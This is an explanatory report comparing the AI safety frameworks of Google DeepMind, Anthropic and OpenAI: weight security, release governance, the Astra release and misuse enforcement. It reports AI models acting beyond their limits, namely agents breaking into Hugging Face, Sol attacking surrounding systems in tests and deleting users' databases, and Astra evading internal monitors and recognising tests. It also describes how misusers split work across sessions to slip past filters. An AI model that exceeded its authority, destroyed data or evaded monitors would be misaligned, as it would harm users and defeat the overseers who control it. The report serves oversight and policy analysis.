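| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Starting point for Google DeepMind's "Security Level 2+" |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Google DeepMind's recommendation for models that substantially speed up AI progress |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable hacking organisations, mostly those of states | Google DeepMind's recommendation for models that automate AI research; Anthropic's for the industry, for novel weapons and automated research |
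| 5 | The top-priority operations of those same organisations | None |

Besides background checks and round-the-clock monitoring, Google DeepMind's Security Level 2+ may include checking training data for tampering, opening untrusted files only in sandboxes, and running red-team exercises that imitate skilled hacking groups. Level 3 may add controls that stop anyone from accessing the weights alone. Level 4 may add stronger isolation of the weights and better protection for data centres.

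Google DeepMind follows RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of specific measures, which RAND did not intend as a complete standard. Two companies could both claim level 3 but have quite different protections.

Google DeepMind's reasons for choosing 2+ are also open to question. For chemical and biological weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. But a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish or sell them, and the company also warns that a leak could be highly damaging. For hacking, it accepts that states might want the model but thinks better automated defences and the harm to innovation are reasons against stronger security.

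Anthropic says that its ASL-3 protections guard the weights well against "most attackers". An earlier version of its policy, version 2.2, was more specific. It said that ASL-3 security should give strong protection against attackers who don't work for a state, and that ASL-4 would protect against those who do.

Version 2.2 also narrowed the range of people the ASL-3 protections had to stop. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025 it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. Later that month it announced that it had put ASL-3 in place. The new wording may have described the protections more accurately, but it also made the standard easier to meet.

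### How companies test weight security

A penetration test usually stays within agreed limits. A red-team exercise often lasts longer, and most staff may not know about it, so it also tests whether the defenders notice an attack. An audit checks that the promised controls exist and that people use them. A penetration test can find weaknesses missing from the auditor's checklist, and an audit can find neglected controls that the testers didn't try.

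Google DeepMind says that Google's security systems undergo penetration tests and other assessments, and that the company uses the results to improve them. Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3 included outside teams that would simulate dishonest employees and attacks through suppliers' software, while other testers would try to get into its buildings. Anthropic also planned to leave fake model weights on its systems. Employees have no good reason to open these files, so an attempt to open one strongly suggests an intruder.

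By August 2026, Anthropic had listed ten controls, including two-person approval for access to the model weights, a ban on unapproved software, and hourly identity checks for the most powerful accounts. It also limits how fast data can leave its network. The weights are very large files, so this can make theft slow enough to notice. If they filled one terabyte and an attacker could send out 10 megabits a second, copying them would take more than nine days. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the public version hides caveats about six of the ten controls and doesn't identify which six.

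Some secrecy is reasonable, since the details would help thieves. But neither company's framework sets a pass mark for these tests, so outsiders can't judge how well a system did. There are also far fewer tests of this kind than attacks on a chatbot. Even if ten independent break-in attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

Attackers can copy some of a model's ability without stealing its weights. They collect its answers and train another model on them, a method called distillation. Anthropic makes this harder by giving users summaries of a model's reasoning and paraphrasing some of the text the model writes between steps of a task. To test these defences, the company trained other models on the altered conversations. Those models gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking than they otherwise would have, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic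 calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone who deliberately tries to get around them.

### Attackers the companies cannot yet stop

Anthropic says ASL-3 is meant to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that can combine several previously unknown security flaws. Anthropic believes no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers.

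It also recommends that once AI can automate research, no one at any AI company, including the chief executive and employees with the highest level of access, should be able to use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard on its own. Google DeepMind thinks background checks and access limits already deal with the risk that its own staff will misuse a model for weapons, hacking or manipulation.

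Theft may become harder to prevent. Anthropic expects to use more data centres, some less secure than others, and it expects attackers to improve faster than defenders. Blocking other ways to copy or misuse a model also makes the weights more valuable to steal. The successful attacks in AISI's Zero Energy test cost little, which suggests that small groups may soon be able to afford attacks that once needed a large team, though nobody was defending that network. The intruder could also be a model acting without orders, as in the Hugging Face breach. Google DeepMind says security should cover the risk of a model copying out its own weights.

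Anthropic aims to make many security improvements by July 2027, and in October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of its data centres. It has also built a prototype that checks whether a chatbot's output came from the expected weights, which could reveal tampering. In May the company doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years, but by October it had built trial versions and planned to run some of its models in isolation "in the near future". The trials mainly measured how much isolation would slow down staff, and did not include the physical security that such a network would need.

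## Who decides whether a model is released?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether the test results for a model and its defences are good enough for release. At Anthropic, the chief executive usually makes that decision with one other employee. Google DeepMind leaves it to a body it doesn't name. Many other people prepare or criticise the evidence, but few of them can stop a release.

### From the test team to the decision

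Anthropic bases release decisions on its risk reports. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues then look for gaps in the evidence and weaknesses in the methods, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The drafters may revise the report in response, but the policy doesn't require it. The decision-makers receive the comments along with the report, so they should still see any objections the drafters ignored.

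Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide whether to go ahead with development or release. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that the company set up to help keep it to its public mission.

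The board and the trust therefore normally hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. Both bodies must explicitly approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which takes into account the danger that other companies' models already pose. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, but Anthropic hasn't promised to delay a release until the review is finished.

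Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and may release models between them. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" release decisions. If a new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis, but the policy doesn't set out the same steps of criticism, approval and notice to the board for that analysis.

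OpenAI staff prepare a Capabilities Report, which gives the test results, and a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the defence against each, how well the defences work and what risk remains. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both reports. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

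The group has no veto. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so a member who objected too often could lose their place. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

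The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the chief executive's decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But a release doesn't need the board's approval beforehand, so the board might act only after the public has the model. OpenAI could still withdraw a chatbot at that point, but it couldn't take back published weights.

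The advisory group also depends on the people who write its reports, and accounts differ on how OpenAI organises them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Neither side disputes that senior staff in separate teams now lead the work on biology and on cybersecurity. Constantin argued that no single team now has an overall view of the risks, while OpenAI said that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. If so, a lot depends on whether she has the time and authority to combine their findings into an overall assessment.

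Google DeepMind gives its decision-makers a clearer power to block a release. Once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, the company can release it only after the "appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk and the safety case. For models that reach the levels for automated research or misalignment, high-risk internal uses need the same approval. Staff must also submit major changes to a safety case after release. But Google DeepMind doesn't identify the governance function, so outsiders can't tell whether its members are independent of the people who built the model, or whether a senior executive can overrule them.

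None of the three frameworks gives anyone outside the company the power to block a release.

### How much risk is acceptable

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the residual risk of severe harm. Its advisory group considers the model's abilities, the possible harms, the strength of the safeguards and the danger from other companies' models. Stein-Perlman complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that "sufficiently minimize" could apply to any dangerous level of ability. He was right that the phrase doesn't specify how much stricter staff should be at the Critical level than at High.

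OpenAI's legal companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, also requires the company to write down why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. Staff can later check the decision against this record, although OpenAI still doesn't publish a figure for acceptable risk.

Anthropic assesses the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, then explains whether the model's benefits to the world justify the total risk. This can allow a riskier model that would, for example, help scientists cure diseases, or rule out a fairly safe model that would do little good. But the company receives much of the benefit as revenue while the public bears most of the risk, and the executive who weighs them is also responsible for the revenue.

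Google DeepMind asks whether it has reduced the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". It also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", so it considers benefits too, but less openly than Anthropic does.

The choice of standard can change whether a company releases a model. Suppose existing models create a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and releasing a new model would raise it to 1.1%. A company that considers only marginal risk has to justify an extra 0.1 percentage points, or about one more catastrophe every thousand years, and might well find that acceptable. If ten companies release such models for the same reason, the yearly chance doubles to 2%, even though no single release looked reckless.

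### When a rival is less careful

All three companies let their rivals' behaviour affect their own standards. OpenAI has an explicit clause that lets it lower its requirements in the relevant area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, with evidence for that claim.

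The last condition is easy to meet if the rival has no safeguards, because almost any filter would then be more protective. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met.

Google DeepMind has no separate clause because it treats rivals' models as one factor in its ordinary misuse assessment, and it doesn't promise to announce when this factor has changed a decision. Anthropic sets more conditions. If it thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Approval by the board and the trust is the strongest protection in any of the three clauses because it takes the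 decision away from the two people who normally make it.

These clauses make the most sense for misuse. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, blocking the request on a second chatbot protects few people, and the filters still hinder legitimate biologists. A company that says in advance when it would relax its rules is also more honest than one that promises never to relax them and then does so under pressure.

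Even for misuse, though, the argument depends on the two models being interchangeable. One might be better at laboratory advice and the other at planning, so an attacker would gain from having both. A company may also struggle to confirm how well a rival's safeguards work, and it has a financial reason to conclude that they are poor.

The argument mostly fails for misaligned models. An attacker may need only one helpful model, so a second might add little danger. But if two companies each run a model that might break into other people's computers on its own, the second model adds its own danger to the first's. Google DeepMind's framework reflects this difference by listing rivals' models among the factors for judging safeguards against misuse, but not for misalignment or automated research. The company can still consider rivals' weaker security when deciding how well to protect its models'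 weights. OpenAI's clause would be better if it were narrower, but it covers all the company's tracked risks, including AI self-improvement.

A company can also commit to being more cautious depending on what its rivals do. Anthropic promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that it can't yet match. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

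The promise about competitors with strong safety measures is easy to escape because it applies only if all of them are careful, so one careless company would release Anthropic from it. If there were four competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of making a strong argument, all four would do so only 41% of the time. The promise about having a lead is also weak because Anthropic would need clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a similar model, and companies keep their unreleased models secret.

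OpenAI's pause in August 2026 showed that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic did not join in, though it began its own pause three months later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. Axios also reported that the leading companies had signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

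OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by the companies with government measures that change their incentives and make it easier for the companies to monitor one another. This would address the underlying problem better than any competitor clause, because each company could slow down knowing that the others had to as well. OpenAI had not yet published its detailed proposals for pacing then.

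### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the company used parts of its framework for the first time. OpenAI first warned the public on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

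OpenAI was already dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a different unreleased model. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It checked each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August it disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research.

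OpenAI's new token-by-token monitoring changed who could stop work inside the company. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

That default is good because doubt leads to a pause. It also appears to let staff on duty stop a model's work without first asking the chief executive, a power the Safety Advisory Group does not have over releases.

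On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest training run under new safety and security requirements. Four days later it confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same announcement, declared its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had required itself to guard against people using Astra for serious cyberattacks and against Astra taking harmful, unauthorised actions. Astra could also take such actions inside the company, so safeguards against them had to be in place before release.

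OpenAI trained Astra to refuse misuse more reliably, and it refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that seemed risky faced broader refusals. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with more defenders to get access later. OpenAI accepted that its filters would sometimes interrupt legitimate users, who could include people whose work was unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

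OpenAI relied on better alignment to prevent unauthorised actions, with monitoring as a second layer. It built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark its agents had been attempting when they broke into Hugging Face. In the test, models had a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a note to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

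There was also evidence against release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. The April 2025 framework had anticipated this problem, suggesting that the case for a Critical model's safeguards should hold up even if the model can undermine them. OpenAI answered that Astra had evaded monitors mainly when told to, and that it broke fewer security rules than Sol in other tests. Those results support the release only if the alignment tests are trustworthy, and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

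OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The table shows how far the framework determined each step.

| Step | Did the April 2025 framework require it? |
|---|---|
| Strengthening safeguards from 7 August, before the rating was certain | Yes. Work must start once a model seems likely to cross a threshold |
| Pausing Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules | Partly. A model forecast to reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development, and one that has reached it calls for a complete halt until standards exist |
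| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | No. OpenAI improvised it after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Token-by-token monitoring and the 30-minute rule | The framework lists monitoring as an example, but the design and the time limit were new |
| Alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use | The framework requires safeguards for internal use, but these tests were new |
| Limited access to advanced hacking abilities | No, but the framework suggests giving some abilities only to trusted users |
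| Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | Yes |
| An updated framework before any model reached Critical | OpenAI had expected to publish one, but didn't |

The rule on halting development had little effect. It requires OpenAI to halt development of a model rated Critical, but OpenAI had not yet given Astra that rating, so it could keep some work going throughout the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as something the framework required, although the rule for a Critical model calls for a halt. By the time OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it had restarted the large run and finished the main safeguards, so it never publicly treated the rule as being in force.

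That reading fits the wording, but it is generous. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. If it had done so here, it would have had to stop all further development of Astra on 7 August until it had specified Critical standards. The security rules it introduced that day may have been meant as those standards, but OpenAI didn't say so.

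The framework was still useful because it defined what counted as dangerous before the model existed, and because it was a public commitment that would have made it embarrassing for OpenAI to carry on as normal. It gave staff much less guidance on what to do next, and they had to design many of the most important measures in a few weeks.

OpenAI similarly announced in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had already begun rewriting the framework. OpenAI wants to combine its safeguards for training and release, and plans to involve outside organisations. A new version should at least set a Critical standard and a rule for pausing after a serious incident. Under the current framework, the Safety Advisory Group will review the changes and make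 a recommendation, and the chief executive will decide whether to accept it.

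## How are the rules enforced on a chatbot in daily use?

Once a chatbot is public, its developer enforces the rules through several checks. The model may refuse a request, filters may block it, software may detect a pattern across many messages, and staff may read the conversation and ban the user. Safety frameworks call for only some of these checks. The others enforce the usage policy, which covers a much wider range of harms than the frameworks do.

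### One message through the layers

If a user asks a chatbot how to make a certain virus spread more easily between animals, the first safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the equivalent rule for violence: the company trains its models to refuse to give instructions that could meaningfully enable it, but to allow factual, historical and educational discussion. Trained refusals handle most plain requests and add almost nothing to the cost of running the model. They are weaker against jailbreaks, and sometimes against users who keep asking. In 2025 OpenAI admitted that its safety features were less reliable in long conversations, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

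Classifier guards can block harmful content that the chatbot fails to refuse. They are separate models, so a user who has persuaded the chatbot to help still has to get past them. A filter on the output can also stop a dangerous answer to a question that looked harmless.

Filters work less well when each message is harmless by itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so no single session revealed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

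Checks across a whole conversation or account are meant to find such patterns. OpenAI uses software to analyze what users write and how they behave, and looks for warning signs that build up over several conversations. Anthropic's investigators also try to link accounts. They connected nine accounts to a team in Russia that was building software for armed drones. The team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so a check on any of those eight alone would have found nothing wrong.

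Software can detect a suspicious pattern but may not show why the user is asking, so a person reviews the flagged exchange. OpenAI's reviewers read it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier behaviour, then dismiss the case, act on it or refer it for deeper investigation.

Staff can also investigate requests that a filter blocks, as a case from May 2026 shows. Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Staff investigated because they were worried that researchers who seemed to be civilians planned to do the work at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

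### Which rules come from the framework

In its framework, Anthropic promises classifier guards only for chemical and biological weapons, along with investigations of how people misuse its models (threat intelligence) and exemptions for trusted users. OpenAI's framework lists refusals and monitoring as examples of safeguards, not as fixed requirements. Bans mostly enforce the usage policy and the terms of service, and OpenAI explains in a separate post when it contacts the police.

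The difference affects how easily a company can weaken a protection. To drop its filters against biological weapons, Anthropic would have to change its framework, which requires board approval and a public record of the change. The framework contains no such promise about hacking, which Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says is covered in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

### Why one filter is not enough

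Dangerous messages are so rare that even a very good filter will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose people send a chatbot a billion messages a day and 100 of them are gravely dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 95 dangerous messages and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flag in 10,500 is correct.

No company could have people read all of these flagged messages. At ten minutes each, a million reviews a day would take almost 21,000 people working eight-hour days. If the company blocked every flagged message instead, it would refuse a million legitimate requests a day.

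Suppose the company adds a second filter of the same quality and acts only when both flag a message. If their errors are independent, the second filter catches 95% of the 95 dangerous messages, leaving about 90, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the million harmless ones, leaving about 1,000. One flag in 12 is now correct, and 23 people could review them all in a day. However, the system now misses ten dangerous messages instead of five.

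| Arrangement | Dangerous messages flagged, out of 100 | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 95 | 1,000,000 |
| Two independent filters, both must agree | 90 | 1,000 |
| Two independent filters, either is enough | 99.75 on average | 2,000,000 |
| Two filters that make identical errors | 95 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, the filters' errors are perfectly correlated, so the second filter adds nothing. Real filters fall between this case and full independence. If two filters learned from similar examples, both may flag the same harmless virology homework. If the second filter repeated just one in ten of the first one's false alarms, 100,000 harmless messages would still be flagged, a hundred times as many as with independent errors.

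Layers are therefore most useful when they rely on different information. A filter that reads one message, a check on the account's history and a person who looks up the research institute are less likely to all make the same mistake than three filters that read the same text.

### From a blocked answer to a ban

The mildest action is to block the reply. A company can also send the request to a weaker model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card disclosed that the company would do this with some requests about advanced AI development without telling users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that AI researchers objected and that Anthropic apologised within days. The company promised that flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8", an older model.

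Anthropic was right to stop switching models silently. Telling users about a switch gives attackers a clue about what the filter detects, but without notice, honest users can't tell whether a poor answer came from the best model or a substitute, and they can't complain about a restriction they don't know about.

Filters can also lead people to use weaker models without any automatic switch. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals, using only two of Anthropic's weakest models because filters on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

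Repeated violations usually bring stronger measures. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. People who ask for child sexual abuse material may get a warning, then a temporary suspension, then a permanent ban, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026).

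When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that people banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export or delete their data.

Bans do not keep determined people out for long. After Anthropic closed the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator returned within days and was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code because the operator had described the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

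### When a company calls the police

OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to other people. A conversation can meet this standard even if the user doesn't name a target, a weapon and a time. Mental health experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI doesn't automatically report people who may harm themselves, out of respect for their privacy, though it may alert a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked to the teenager's.

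The threshold drew criticism after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had flagged and banned the attacker's account in 2025 but decided the case didn't meet its standard for telling the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test* argues for reporting credible signs of violence sooner. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI promised to give the country's police a direct contact point and to study further how it assesses such risks.

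OraCore is right that a ban doesn't stop someone from carrying out an attack. But far more people write angry or violent things than go on to hurt anyone, so a lower threshold for contacting the police would also send them to many people who were never going to act. Reviewing borderline cases more carefully would help with both problems, although it would cost more and require staff to read more private conversations.

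OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes one case that the company cited as evidence that referrals help. A Brazilian farmer had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's government. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

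If the lawyer is right about the replies, investigators saw only half of the exchange and could not tell whether the chatbot had discouraged the man, encouraged him or treated the conversation as fiction.

### Trusted access

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can send the same words, and a filter cannot distinguish between the two people by the words alone. Under trusted access, a company therefore checks who a customer is and then relaxes some restrictions.

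Anthropic's 2026 threat report describes two researchers who used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or weapons. The biology filter mostly let them continue because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably judge intent in such technical work, and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

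OpenAI has a programme for security staff called Daybreak. Its *Security* news page lists an expansion of Daybreak on 10 August 2026 and a version for "frontline defenders" on 3 September. Its *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November. Anthropic gives some outside testers unreleased models with weaker hacking safeguards. After incidents on testers' systems, it asked all the testers to commit to a set of safe practices, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

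Vetting also has weaknesses. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, some at credible institutions, so a check of professional credentials might well have approved them. Someone can also steal a trusted customer's access. And a company can be careless about whom it trusts. The Next Web reported that Anthropic left contractors' chats unfiltered for 11 months. Exemptions are safer when they cover only what a person's job requires and the company keeps monitoring their use.

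### What the enforcement figures show

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the largest enforcement numbers. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. It also sent 15,079 reports to the US centre that collects evidence of child sexual abuse. Most came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images.

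| Measure | Figure | What the company leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts Anthropic banned, January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | The reasons, and how many accounts belonged to the same people |
| Appeals to Anthropic in the same period | 398,000, of which 42,000 succeeded | How many wrongly banned users never appealed |
| Anthropic's child-safety reports in the same period | 15,079 | How many users they involved, and what happened next |
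| OpenAI's police referrals, July to September 2026 | More than 200 | Countries, arrests, false alarms and earlier totals |

The jump in bans could be due to more misuse, better detection, more customers or a surge in fake accounts. Anthropic also bans people for signing up from countries it doesn't serve, so the total doesn't show how many users were dangerous.

Anthropic reversed at least 42,000 bans on appeal, or 0.4% of the total. But only 3.5% of banned accounts appealed, and about 11% of those appeals succeeded. If the same share of all bans were wrong, there would be about 1.2 million mistaken bans. That is probably much too high, since people who did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. The wide gap between the two numbers means the published figures give only a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes.

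Threat reports have more detail, but companies choose which cases to include. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld the names, countries and exact research subjects of the scientists involved, partly because it was unsure of their aims. A more systematic search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

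OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to including bans, referrals by country or the number of chats it ends. Error rates would be the most useful addition, because a large number of bans can come from good detection or from careless filters.

### Privacy and stored conversations

A filter can score a message and then discard it, but a company has to keep the conversations, or at least a record of what it flagged, to notice a plan that develops over two months. Stored conversations also let a company find its own mistakes. Anthropic, for example, could search its contractors' chats for misuse only because it had kept them.

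Many users dislike being watched. Al-Sibai described an angry reaction when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report threats to the police. heise online reports in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* that it asked whether OpenAI scans every conversation, including those of paying customers. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that its automated systems work "at scale" and that reviewers have limited access to user information on secure systems, but it didn't say how many conversations the reviewers read.

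A company probably can't enforce any rules without some scanning. But it chooses how long to keep conversations and how often its staff read them, and it could explain and report on those choices without helping attackers.

### Where enforcement stops

Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store their conversations. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. Filters can still check each message as it arrives, but investigators can't search past conversations for patterns. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content, and after the bans its users kept reaching Claude through other companies with the same arrangement.

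A reseller hides its users differently, by putting many customers behind one account, so it is hard to judge any one of them from the account's history. One such account that Anthropic found served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had Claude draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Stolen access causes a similar problem. Hackers used one company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

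Many legitimate products also run on another company's model. Much of the enforcement then depends on the company selling the product, because it may be the only one that knows its users' ages or can warn them individually. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes ready-made rules that developers can use with a free safety model to build their own filters. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* added guidance on preventing such abuse. These resources make good practice easier, but a careless developer can ignore them.

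A company can enforce almost none of its rules on a model once it publishes the weights. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* presents local control as an advantage for governments and institutions whose data can't leave the country. But local control also prevents the developer from seeing messages, updating a filter or banning anyone. The weights still include trained refusals, but users can often remove them with a little further training.

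A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. If the developer then publishes the weights, every copy has this safeguard built in.

However, a model that is good at programming can probably work out much of what its developer removed, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train it on the missing material. Defenders also get the same weakened model as everyone else.

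## What happens when problems appear after release?

A released model can become more dangerous even if its developer never changes it. Users try tasks that no tester thought of, and better tools or prompts can bring out abilities that the model did not show in tests. Attackers find and share new jailbreaks. Developers also update their models, and an update that improves one behaviour can make another worse.

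Some faults appear only when many people use a model for real work. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an incident database, records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire business databases without their consent. Testers could have found this fault using dummy files, but only if they had thought to recreate the situations that triggered it.

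### When a company must test again

A framework can tie retesting to a fixed schedule, to the computing power used in training, or to signs that a model has become more capable. Of the three main frameworks, only Anthropic's uses a fixed schedule.

| Framework | What calls for a new assessment | What this could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months since the last risk report; a public model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed; an internal model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Between reports, a released model that behaves worse without becoming more capable |
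| OpenAI, version 2 | A new or updated release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | A model that becomes more capable because users build better tools for it |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | A version with meaningful new abilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | A series of gains that each seem too small to matter |

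Anthropic no longer uses its rule on effective compute. The rule was easier to check, but it would not have caught a change in behaviour that needed little extra compute.

Customers could use a new Anthropic model for about seven months before a risk report covered it. Since July 2026, each report has had to cover only the models Anthropic was using on a date it chooses, up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date would not be covered until the next report, which could come six months after the current one. For a riskier internal model, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days, but the 30 days start only when the company decides that the model is riskier.

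Anthropic compares each new public model with every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, including in system cards, so a series of small improvements could avoid a separate analysis. The regular report should still cover them, which is a good reason to require regular reports as well as a capability test for deciding when a model needs its own analysis.

### How companies look for new faults

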